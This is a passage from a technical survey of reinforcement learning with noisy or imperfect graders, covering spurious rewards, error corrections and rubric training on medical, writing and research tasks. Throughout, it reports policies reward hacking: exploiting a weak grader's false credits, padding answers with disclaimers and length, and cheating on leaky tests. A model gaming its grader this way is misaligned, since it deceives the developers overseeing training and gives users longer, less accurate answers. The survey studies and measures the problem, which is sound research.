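A wrong label does harm only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise, every attempt scores zero and the label has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) sorts wrong labels on this basis. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as labels, the policy ended up well below its starting accuracy, though by this logic such labels should be nearly harmless. One possible reason is that GRPO strongly reinforces a single lucky match in a group, along with the reasoning that preceded it.

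The harm from grader errors also depends on whether they fall on whole questions or on single answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that errors on single answers did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards for all answers to a question, on up to 15% of questions, kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected reversals of single answers to do little harm.

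GRPO compares answers within a group, which may explain this. If all 16 answers in a group are right, reversing all 16 rewards leaves them equal, and the policy doesn't change. Reversing only one gives that correct answer an advantage of −3.9. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't make this comparison, so their expectation may not carry over to GRPO.

Tolerance for grader error also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. Llama was weak at these problems even with clean rewards. When a policy rarely succeeds, there are few correct answers to reinforce, so chance could dominate a short run.

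Training settings could also affect how much grader error reinforcement learning can tolerate. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also review, reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points when rewards were randomly reversed. Its training runs lasted a fixed time, penalized drift and omitted the usual cap on updates. Restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points.

The survey resolves most of the conflict by classifying errors according to whether the policy can exploit them. Random errors mainly slow learning, while errors the policy can trigger to its advantage cause learning to stall or collapse. Repeatable errors that it can't exploit tend to reduce accuracy somewhat or not at all. For example, one set of leaky programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. This classification is convincing for the experiments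 with planted errors, but it is harder to use with a real grader because developers may not know which kind of error they have until the policy finds it.

### From injected errors to real graders

If a model grader's mistakes were random, even a fairly poor grader would be accurate enough for training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* varied the rates of false positives and false negatives separately on programming problems. The policy's best score stayed between 0.86 and 0.91 in every run where at least one of the rates was 30% or lower. Most of these are single runs, and the paper warns against using them to decide which kind of error is worse. However, the policy stalled at 0.704 when trained with a real model grader with 4 billion parameters, whereas it reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader.

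According to Gupta and Joshi, *VerifyBench* (2026) found that graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. The theory for random errors predicts steady progress at that value, so those graders' mistakes were probably not random.

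The result closest to a soft task is more encouraging. Lv and colleagues trained reward models to predict which of two replies to an open-ended question people found more helpful, stopping the training early to get versions with 65%, 75% and 85% accuracy. GPT-4o then compared replies from policies trained with these versions. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net margin of only 4% of comparisons, but the one trained with the 65% version did much worse. Human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4o's judgments.

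This fits the optimists' claim that a noisy grader can be good enough, but training lasted only 200 steps, which gave the policy little time to learn to exploit the grader's flaws. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model withstood random reversals in mathematics about as well as the 7-billion one, but it fared worse on the open-ended questions, where training with an ordinary reward model collapsed. The reward model's mistakes apparently harmed the smaller model more than random ones did.

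When a grader uses a rubric, J measures only how well it marks individual criteria. A cheap grader of medical rubrics had a J of about 0.83 when its marks were compared with those of stronger models. The next section describes what happened to policies trained with it.

### Rewards that contain no information

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the theory predicts no improvement from them.

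The benchmark may be the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly made arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, only correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training erratic, and reversed rewards made performance collapse quickly.

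*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorization can't be the full explanation. Both models it tested, a Qwen and a Llama, also improved with random rewards on some kinds of logic puzzle they were already good at, but not on the harder kinds. The paper concludes that a model tolerates bad rewards on tasks that suit its existing abilities.

Shao and colleagues' explanation was instead that the cap on updates favours what the model already tends to do, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. A later analysis found that effect too small to matter. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

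Whatever the mechanism, the result shows that the untrained model is a weak baseline. Researchers who compare a trained policy only with that baseline would credit the grader with all 29.1 points, even though random rewards could produce 21.4 of them. The supposedly wrong labels in that line of work also helped more than wrong labels should have, because some were correct. Zhu and Kang had to exclude 16.4% of the labels they examined for this reason.

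The same problem affects experiments with rubrics. A policy might score better after rubric training because it has learned to write longer, tidier answers, which many other rewards would also have taught it. A fair test compares it with a second policy trained with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone. Gupta and Joshi recommend both controls, more than one model family, and test questions newer than the model.

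### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a grader's error rates, they can adjust for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, proposes two ways of doing this, which Gupta and Joshi compare. The backward correction follows from the definition of J:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − share of bad answers accepted) / J

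For the grader in the worked example, the correction changes a recorded 1 to 1.17 and a recorded 0 to −0.5. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The correction also makes rewards more variable, because it divides by J. At a J of 0.1, it would multiply every difference between rewards by ten. It must be applied after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it.

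The forward correction needs only the rate of false negatives. Developers can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected reward.

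Fixing the checker can work about as well as correcting the reward. *TinyV* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to review answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. It gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer.

Both corrections assume random errors. When Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on wrong labels, it brought no consistent improvement, even though they supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive, but the backward correction probably wouldn't help, because it gives every accepted answer the same reward. The phrase that always passes would earn 1.17 each time, while correct answers would average 1.

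### What small models can't settle

These experiments used mostly small Qwen models, and Rad and colleagues tested their theory on only one. The main exception is Zhu and Kang's study, which trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters to translate questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and found errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. Evidently, errors in the training examples harm large models too, at least when most of the examples are wrong.

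Larger policies could be more tolerant of random errors, because they solve more problems at the outset and learning is fastest at medium difficulty. Exploitable errors differ because a policy can exploit one only if it can produce the output that triggers it. Gupta and Joshi describe an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that hardly cheated even after training on examples of cheating, while two Qwen models did cheat. Tests on weak policies may therefore miss flaws that a stronger policy would find.

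J can also shrink as policies improve. The same survey reports that in *Variation in Verification* (2026), a grader working without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest. At 17%, J is positive only if the grader accepts more than 83% of correct answers. On the hardest quarter of problems, it rejected 49% of correct answers. If both figures held at once, J would be negative on the hardest problems, where a strong policy has most left to learn. The study used fixed sets of answers and trained no policy, so it doesn't show that this happens in training, but it suggests that a J measured on a small model's answers is a poor guide to J on a large model's.

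## Rubric training on medical, scientific and professional answers

The experiments with injected errors covered only the grader's mistakes, but a rubric can also leave out part of what makes an answer good. Studies of medical, scientific, financial and legal questions have found both problems, and one study from the data company Scale AI measured them separately.

### Two benchmarks and their graders

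Most of the results below are scores on HealthBench, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Developers can train on some of the conversations and test on others, but the same kind of criteria then defines success in both training and testing. PRBench has expert rubrics for 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law. Its scoring formula also gives credit for each listed fault that an answer avoids, so an answer that meets none of the positive criteria can score above zero. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

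Both benchmarks use a language model to apply the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI study, tested how well five models do this. The models marked about 3,200 criteria in medicine and about 3,200 in science, which human experts had also marked. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A model scores high only if it finds most of the criteria an answer meets and most of those it fails, and is usually right when it marks a criterion either way.

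| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

According to the paper, the last three scores are in the range that HealthBench and PRBench report for agreement between people. They also nearly equal those of gpt-oss-120b, a much cheaper model. Experts may disagree too often for any grader to match their marks much better. If so, this kind of test can't be used to check whether graders are still improving, and the optimists' third premise requires that they are.

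### Reported gains on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from reference answers. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a plain score from 1 to 10. A model trained with rubrics on science questions beat one trained on the plain score by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The science gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, while GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers both in training and on HealthBench.

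The comparison of rubric writers described earlier also included rewards without a rubric. On the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the policy scored 23.9% after training on a plain score and 31.7% when the grader also had a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer and 35.9% with one written from a reference answer. Adding either a reference answer or a rubric therefore raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12.

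Fixed, generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than criteria written for each question. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the ones about pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfall criteria because they would have to foresee the mistakes of the model being trained. Alternatively, HealthBench may miss much of the benefit of pitfall criteria, since it mostly rewards what an answer contains.

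The largest gain comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who report raising Qwen3-14B from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench using *RubricHub*, a large, automatically generated collection of rubrics. The rubrics alone probably don't explain a gain of that size. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained an older model half as large with rubrics from the same collection, its score rose from 21.4 to 31.6.

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, do without both physicians and reference answers. Their method has four steps:

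1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model merges them into one answer.
3. The same copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the merged answer.
4. GPT-4o marks the eight original answers, and each one's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

This extends voting to soft tasks, because a grader can check whether each reply about high blood pressure suggests exercise, however it is worded.

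On 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters improved by up to 30% relative to their untrained versions. The self-written rubrics worked better than a grader that judged directly whether each answer matched the merged one. On two of the three models, they also worked about as well as physicians' rubrics, even though physicians' rubrics defined the test. Progress levelled off once the policy's answers were so alike that merging them added little.

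This result seems to count against the third view, because the standard comes from the model itself. But GPT-4o graded both the training and the test here too. The policy may also have improved without better medical judgement. A merged answer can include points that only one or two of the eight answers made, so criteria based on it reward the policy for including more points, which may not make the answers better.

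### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate real improvement from reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub. They ran the training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with gpt-oss-120b. They did the same with 19,806 science questions. The reference grader was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training.

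Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1%. The figure of 0.83 given earlier as the cheap grader's J is really this rate of agreement, and its J must be lower. The paper reports errors as shares of all judgements: GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly refused 6.8%. To calculate J, the wrong credits have to be a share of the unmet criteria and the wrong refusals a share of the met ones. If a share m of the criteria is really met, then

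J = 1 − 0.068/m − 0.103/(1 − m)

J therefore depends on m but cannot exceed 0.66. The limit for gpt-oss-120b is 0.84. If the errors were random, either grader could still be good enough for steady progress.

To test whether the policy was exploiting grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers to the same 300 test questions every 25 training steps. At each check, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

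The 65% covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the whole reward was false. Once real progress slows, the grader's mistakes make up more of what is left to gain, so the share could rise even if the policy exploited errors no faster than before. However, the figures are conservative, because a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if all three panel members rejected it.

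HealthBench scores give a more direct picture of the medical runs. GPT-4.1 marked these answers.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Training with the weak grader worked almost as well for the first 200 steps. After that, the policy lost about a fifth of its gains while the weak grader's reward kept rising. This fits the weak version of the sceptics' view.

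The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Within this range, larger policies exploited the grader about as much as smaller ones.

Most of the grader's mistakes were mundane. Using a language model to classify 53,447 wrong credits, Mahmoud and colleagues found three types in similar proportions:

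- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic or made a related claim, but not the one required.

Suppose a criterion requires a reply to send the feverish baby to hospital and explain why fever is dangerous at that age. A grader that makes the most common mistake gives full credit to a reply that only sends the baby to hospital. The policy can therefore earn undeserved credit by writing answers that come close to meeting many criteria, without discovering a nonsense string like the one Karpathy described. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. According to the paper,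 this suggests that the weaknesses belong to rubric grading in general, not to one model.

### Rubrics that favour worse answers

The study's most important result suggests that a strong grader does not solve most of the problem. The panel of three models compared medical answers from the policy trained with the strong grader with those from the original model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 questions. When it judged without a rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

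The models also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column shows how the ratings changed when the same policy answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
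| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

On HealthBench, the policy's rubric score rose by about ten points while its overall rating fell slightly. A higher HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence of better answers, including in the studies by Gunjal, Li, Jayalath and their colleagues. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different model and reward and found the same disagreement between rubric scores and preferences judged without a rubric.

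Overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. The drop was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original policy.

The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about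 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Another of their measurements suggests why longer answers earn more reward. When the researchers put the rubric into the original model's instructions, its answers in medicine scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubric they scored 0.25, and training with the weak grader never raised that above 0.38. So the model could already satisfy most of the criteria and mainly lacked information about which points the rubric's author had chosen. Without that information, the best strategy is to mention everything that might be in the rubric. If a remark has a one-in-ten chance of earning points and nothing counts against length, adding it raises the expected reward. A false remark loses points only if a criterion covers it.

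This account is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it, because its evidence is correlational and the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics that give more weight to errors. Physicians' rubrics may be somewhat better balanced, since about 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench is on correctness and things to avoid, but 76.1% still rewards answers for including particular content.

The preference for the original model may also be exaggerated. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the models to rank an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, and the trained policy's answers fit the first description rather well. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so that one or two minor ones earn a 5 and three or four earn a 3. A longer answer can therefore score lower even if the same share of its claims is wrong. For a given question,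 answers that met more of the "contains" criteria tended to make more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was hardly larger.

Whether that matters depends on the reader. A doctor skimming a long answer might discard the errors, while a worried parent might act on one. In all these comparisons, language models judged the trained policy's answers, as they did in the HealthBench tests by Gunjal and Jayalath and their colleagues. Experts marked criteria in the Scale AI study, but on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policy. Blind comparisons by doctors of answers from before and after training would be much better evidence about medical quality.

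The results still fit poorly with the optimists' view. Training improved completeness, which a list can specify, but harmed accuracy and relevance, which the list mostly left out. This is close to the third view's prediction of gains "only on points that a criterion can settle". Optimists can reasonably hope that a better rubric would fix the problem, but they could then no longer claim that writing down what good work looks like is enough.

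### Why cheap graders looked good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They screened 52 models as graders of HealthBench answers and chose 12 to train policies. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on HealthBench and the largest also on PRBench. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the policies' answers to held-out tasks.

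The prices differ greatly. The middle column shows the cost of grading one answer to each of 1,000 HealthBench tasks, and the last column scales that cost to the 96,000 answers in a 100-step training run.

| Grader | Cost per 1,000 tasks | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | about $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | about $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | about $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | about $43 |
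| gpt-oss-20b | $0.08 | about $8 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token, since Opus cost nearly 300 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but used only about four times as many tokens. Part of it also comes from how the models graded, because Opus and GPT-5.5 marked one criterion per call and reasoned at greater length, while the cheap graders marked up to three at a time. A run in which answers grow longer would cost more than the table shows.

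Training with Gemma 4 26B as the grader led to scores an average of 1 point out of 100 below those from the best grader tested in each comparison, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Using the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy, usually gpt-oss-20b, led to scores an average of 2.7 points below the best. On the full mixture of HealthBench tasks, this choice led to a score 6.2 points below the best and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

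Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse. They also never trained a policy with Opus or GPT-5.5 as the grader because of the cost. The study therefore shows that some cheap graders come close to the best of those tested, but it doesn't show whether they match the most expensive ones. The test sets were small (140 HealthBench tasks and 53 to 55 in each PRBench field), and the researchers didn't systematically repeat the runs, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

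A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how well it would work in training. On HealthBench's hard tasks, Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did. But the 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 0.16 before training, scored 0.08 after training with Qwen3-8B as the grader and 0.34 with Gemma. The paper doesn't explain why training with Qwen3-8B lowered the score.

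Very weak graders could also do harm. LFM2 24B was right about 52% of the time on the hard tasks, giving a J of roughly 0.08. The smallest policy trained with it fell from 0.08 to 0.03, and its answers shrank to about one token. But the largest policy rose from 0.16 to 0.21 with the same grader, more than a quarter of its gain with the best graders, even though the marks contained almost no information. As with random rewards in mathematics, part of the improvement may have little to do with the grading.

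Plesner and colleagues measured something different from the Scale AI study, which their results seem to contradict. They scored the final answers with rubrics from the benchmark they had trained on. If those rubrics reward long, exhaustive answers, so does the test, regardless of who applies the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found the faults that no criterion mentioned only when answers were judged without the rubric.

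There are signs that the same thing happened in the cheap-grader runs. With every grader, average answers on PRBench grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit, which would leave a legal memo incomplete. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and they say the extra length could be either useful detail or padding.

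The length of training explains more of the disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about a million graded answers, roughly ten times as many as a HealthBench run in the other study. After 50 steps, when these runs had used about 100,000 graded answers, training with the weak grader and training with the strong one had led to the same HealthBench score. The gap was about 1 point after 100 steps and 4 points after 450. If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped early, they too might have concluded that a weak grader was good enough.

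A grader can be both cheap and fairly strong, so a developer can afford a fairly strong one even for a long run. Mahmoud and colleagues call gpt-oss-120b a strong grader, and it was one of the 12 in the cheap-grader study, where it cost about an eighteenth as much as Opus when both graded in the same way. Paying for a frontier grader would not add the criteria missing from the rubric, so the money saved on grading is probably better spent on the rubric.

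## Rubric training on writing and research assistance

Writing and research test rubric training harder than medicine does, because whoever writes a rubric has to decide in advance what makes a response good. Physicians can largely agree on what a reply about a feverish baby must contain, but editors agree much less about what makes a short story good, and it may not be clear whether a research plan is good until someone has carried it out.

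A grader in these fields can check facts against a source, see whether the work covers a list of points, and judge taste and originality, which can't be checked against a source or list. Progress on one of these is weak evidence of progress on the others. In medicine, for example, rubric training made answers more complete but less accurate.

### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba addressed taste in writing directly in *Writing-Zero*. They were wary of reward models that give each text an absolute score, because models trained on such scores often add a long explanation of how well a story meets the user's request, even when the story doesn't.

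Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter grader to compare two texts. It writes down principles that suit the pair, criticizes both texts, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. It was trained on about 10,000 pairs of texts with a recorded preference, and was rewarded for scoring the preferred text higher. This makes grading a checkable task, with the recorded preferences as the answer key. The grader learns the tastes behind those preferences, whether they are good or bad.

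Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble grading even pairs that a reward model considered clear-cut. To get examples of good critiques, Jia and colleagues selected 1,000 such pairs and had Claude judge each one in both orders. Claude favoured the text that came first about 60% of the time, and it chose the preferred text in both orders for only 500 pairs.

To train the writer, the method picks one of the policy's own texts at random as a temporary reference, and the grader compares the others with it. A text that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and one that doesn't gets −1. Suppose the policy writes four stories, and the grader would rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. If B is the reference, training reinforces A and discourages C and D. If D is the reference, training reinforces A, B and C. Averaged over the three other stories as references, B's advantage is a third and C's is minus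 a third, so over many updates the average advantages follow the full ranking. Each group of four takes three comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair.

The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so near-random verdicts on stories of nearly equal quality add noise. Even so, the writing model improved steadily during training and was less prone to reward hacking than one trained on absolute scores. But the curve behind this comparison comes from another reward model, so it can't show whether readers would enjoy the stories more.

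### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues compare every pair of stories in a group on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. They add the criteria in order, starting with following the prompt, then plot and character, then style, and finally originality. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so when they add the sixth, each of the first five counts for a tenth.

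The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps after training models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The next table separates the effect of comparing stories from the effect of adding criteria gradually. It shows how often a trained 4-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version on FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark, as judged by GPT-5.2.

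| How the grader marks stories | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

The headline result of 73.9% depends more on the comparisons than on the curriculum, which introduces the criteria gradually. Using comparisons instead of absolute scores added 12 points without the curriculum and 18 with it. The curriculum added 4 points when used with comparisons and nothing when used with absolute scores. Each figure comes from only 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, so a 4-point difference could be chance. Three further runs with the criteria in random order had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. These results make it more likely that the curriculum helps, but not that its progression towards originality does.

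Comparisons between answers seem to matter most on tasks where quality depends on taste. On health questions, they added only about 1 point once the curriculum was in place. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a grader doesn't need a second answer to score criteria such as whether a reply lists side effects.

Among the Qwen models, the gains grew with model size, but GPT-5.2 still judged the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories worse overall than those of two larger models without this training. The smaller model won 40.0% of comparisons with a model twice its size, up from 12.1% before training, and 27.9% of comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter model, up from 1.8%.

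The method also takes a lot of compute. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so with all 13 criteria in use the grader gives 364 verdicts per prompt. That is practical for stories of about 1,000 tokens, but much less so for long research reports.

The runs were also short, despite their 1,300 steps. Even if each step used eight prompts with eight stories each, the policy wrote only about 83,000 stories, fewer samples than the medical runs needed to expose a weak grader's flaws. The steady improvement is still an advantage over a fixed rubric, but it is little evidence of how a run ten times as long would go.

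### Graders that prefer machine prose

Ranking one model's drafts doesn't require a grader to recognize excellent writing by someone else. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether graders can do this. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer-science papers and had a model write the missing section at about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each served as writer and as judge, and the judges saw every pair of sections in both orders.

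Model judges chose the model-written section over the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the model-written section scored higher every time.

These figures are evidence against the graders only if the published sections were better. Li and colleagues assume they were, because they had selected high-quality papers. A LessWrong post, *on slop 1*, offers some support. Its author blindly ranked human-written text against a model's rewrites and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while a model grader preferred it in 5%. But this is only one reader's taste, and *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), which had expert writers annotate news articles, found that yes-or-no verdicts on whether a text is "slop", or poor machine prose, vary from person to person.

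The rubrics in Meta's study listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded an introduction that retold the whole paper. Human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. Rewarding coverage is a familiar fault in rubrics, and here it worked against taste even though the length was fixed.

Li and colleagues then realigned the rubrics to expert writing:

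1. A model writes a rubric for each missing section, following a general instruction on what to look for. It sees the rest of the paper but not the original section.
2. A grader uses the rubric to score the expert's section and a machine-written one.
3. Another model studies the cases where the machine scored higher and revises the general instruction. It has orders to favour the expert for reasons of quality, not superficial signs.
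4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the version that puts the experts furthest ahead.

The rubrics were revised using eight papers and checked on five others. On those five, the experts' sections went from scoring 4.2 points below the machine's to scoring 2.8 points above them. Most of the change came from lower scores for the machine's sections. The revised rubrics reward an author for including only what belongs in a section.

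The best evidence that rubrics made this way do more than detect machine prose is that they score human papers higher when the writing is better. Well-written papers score 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's sections, average ones 0.95 higher and poorly written ones 0.37 higher. If the rubrics only detected machine prose, the three gaps should be about equal.

The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to write paper sections. After each round of training, they made new rubrics aimed at its remaining weaknesses. They kept the third set for testing. The scores below are scaled so that the human experts score 10.

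| Stage | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics, not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on both sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, the model scored above the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell sharply on the second set of rubrics and did not improve on the third. A developer who looked only at the training rubrics would have concluded that the model now wrote better than people. The second round reversed the decline and also raised the score on the unused rubrics. That gain is better evidence of real improvement, although the same procedure produced all three sets.

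Results on other kinds of writing were mixed. When the task was to continue stories by established authors, one round of training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5's 6.8. When the task was to write sections of Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the grader used to train it was too weak. Another likely reason is that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, since it got only an article's title and a section heading, often on an obscure subject, and rewarding good prose can't supply facts it doesn't know.

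The story rubrics also missed an obvious change in style. The average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. Li and colleagues added a small program that rewards a text for matching the human original on measures like sentence length. This reward brought the average down to about 20 words, and the rubric score was 8.2 with or without it.

The grader's strength also mattered. Even with the realigned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B ranked machine-written stories above the human authors' work, whereas stronger graders did not. This is consistent with the result from Motwani and colleagues, whose even smaller grader only had to choose between drafts by one small model. A grader can tell a weak story from a slightly better one and still fail to recognize a very good one. Self-grading may therefore improve a model that writes poorly only until the model can no longer recognize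 better writing.

### Rubrics built from searches and papers

Rubrics for research assistance can draw on outside sources. Several developers now offer "deep research" systems, which search for sources over many steps and write long reports that cite them. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters for this work. A language model writes the first rubric for each question from search results, then adds criteria during training based on the policy's latest reports. The added criteria can cover facts that the policy has just found. They can also penalize new ways of cheating, a defence that the next section examines. The main results are scores on four long-answer benchmarks graded by language models.

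In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) do all the research before training. For each question, a model searches in several rounds for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes. It then turns its findings into short yes-or-no criteria, and a policy's reward is the share of these criteria that its report meets. 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, gives the example of how much sugar a person should eat in a day. The model looks up the recommendations and works out which kinds of sugar each one covers. It can then write criteria that check whether a report gives the right figure and distinguishes the kinds of sugar.

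Rubrics that a model writes from memory tend to reward clarity and good organization, which almost any fluent report has. Searching first gives the grader facts to check, so this method comes closer to the standard from outside the model that the third view requires. The search can still miss a fact or return a false one, and the grader cannot detect either error.

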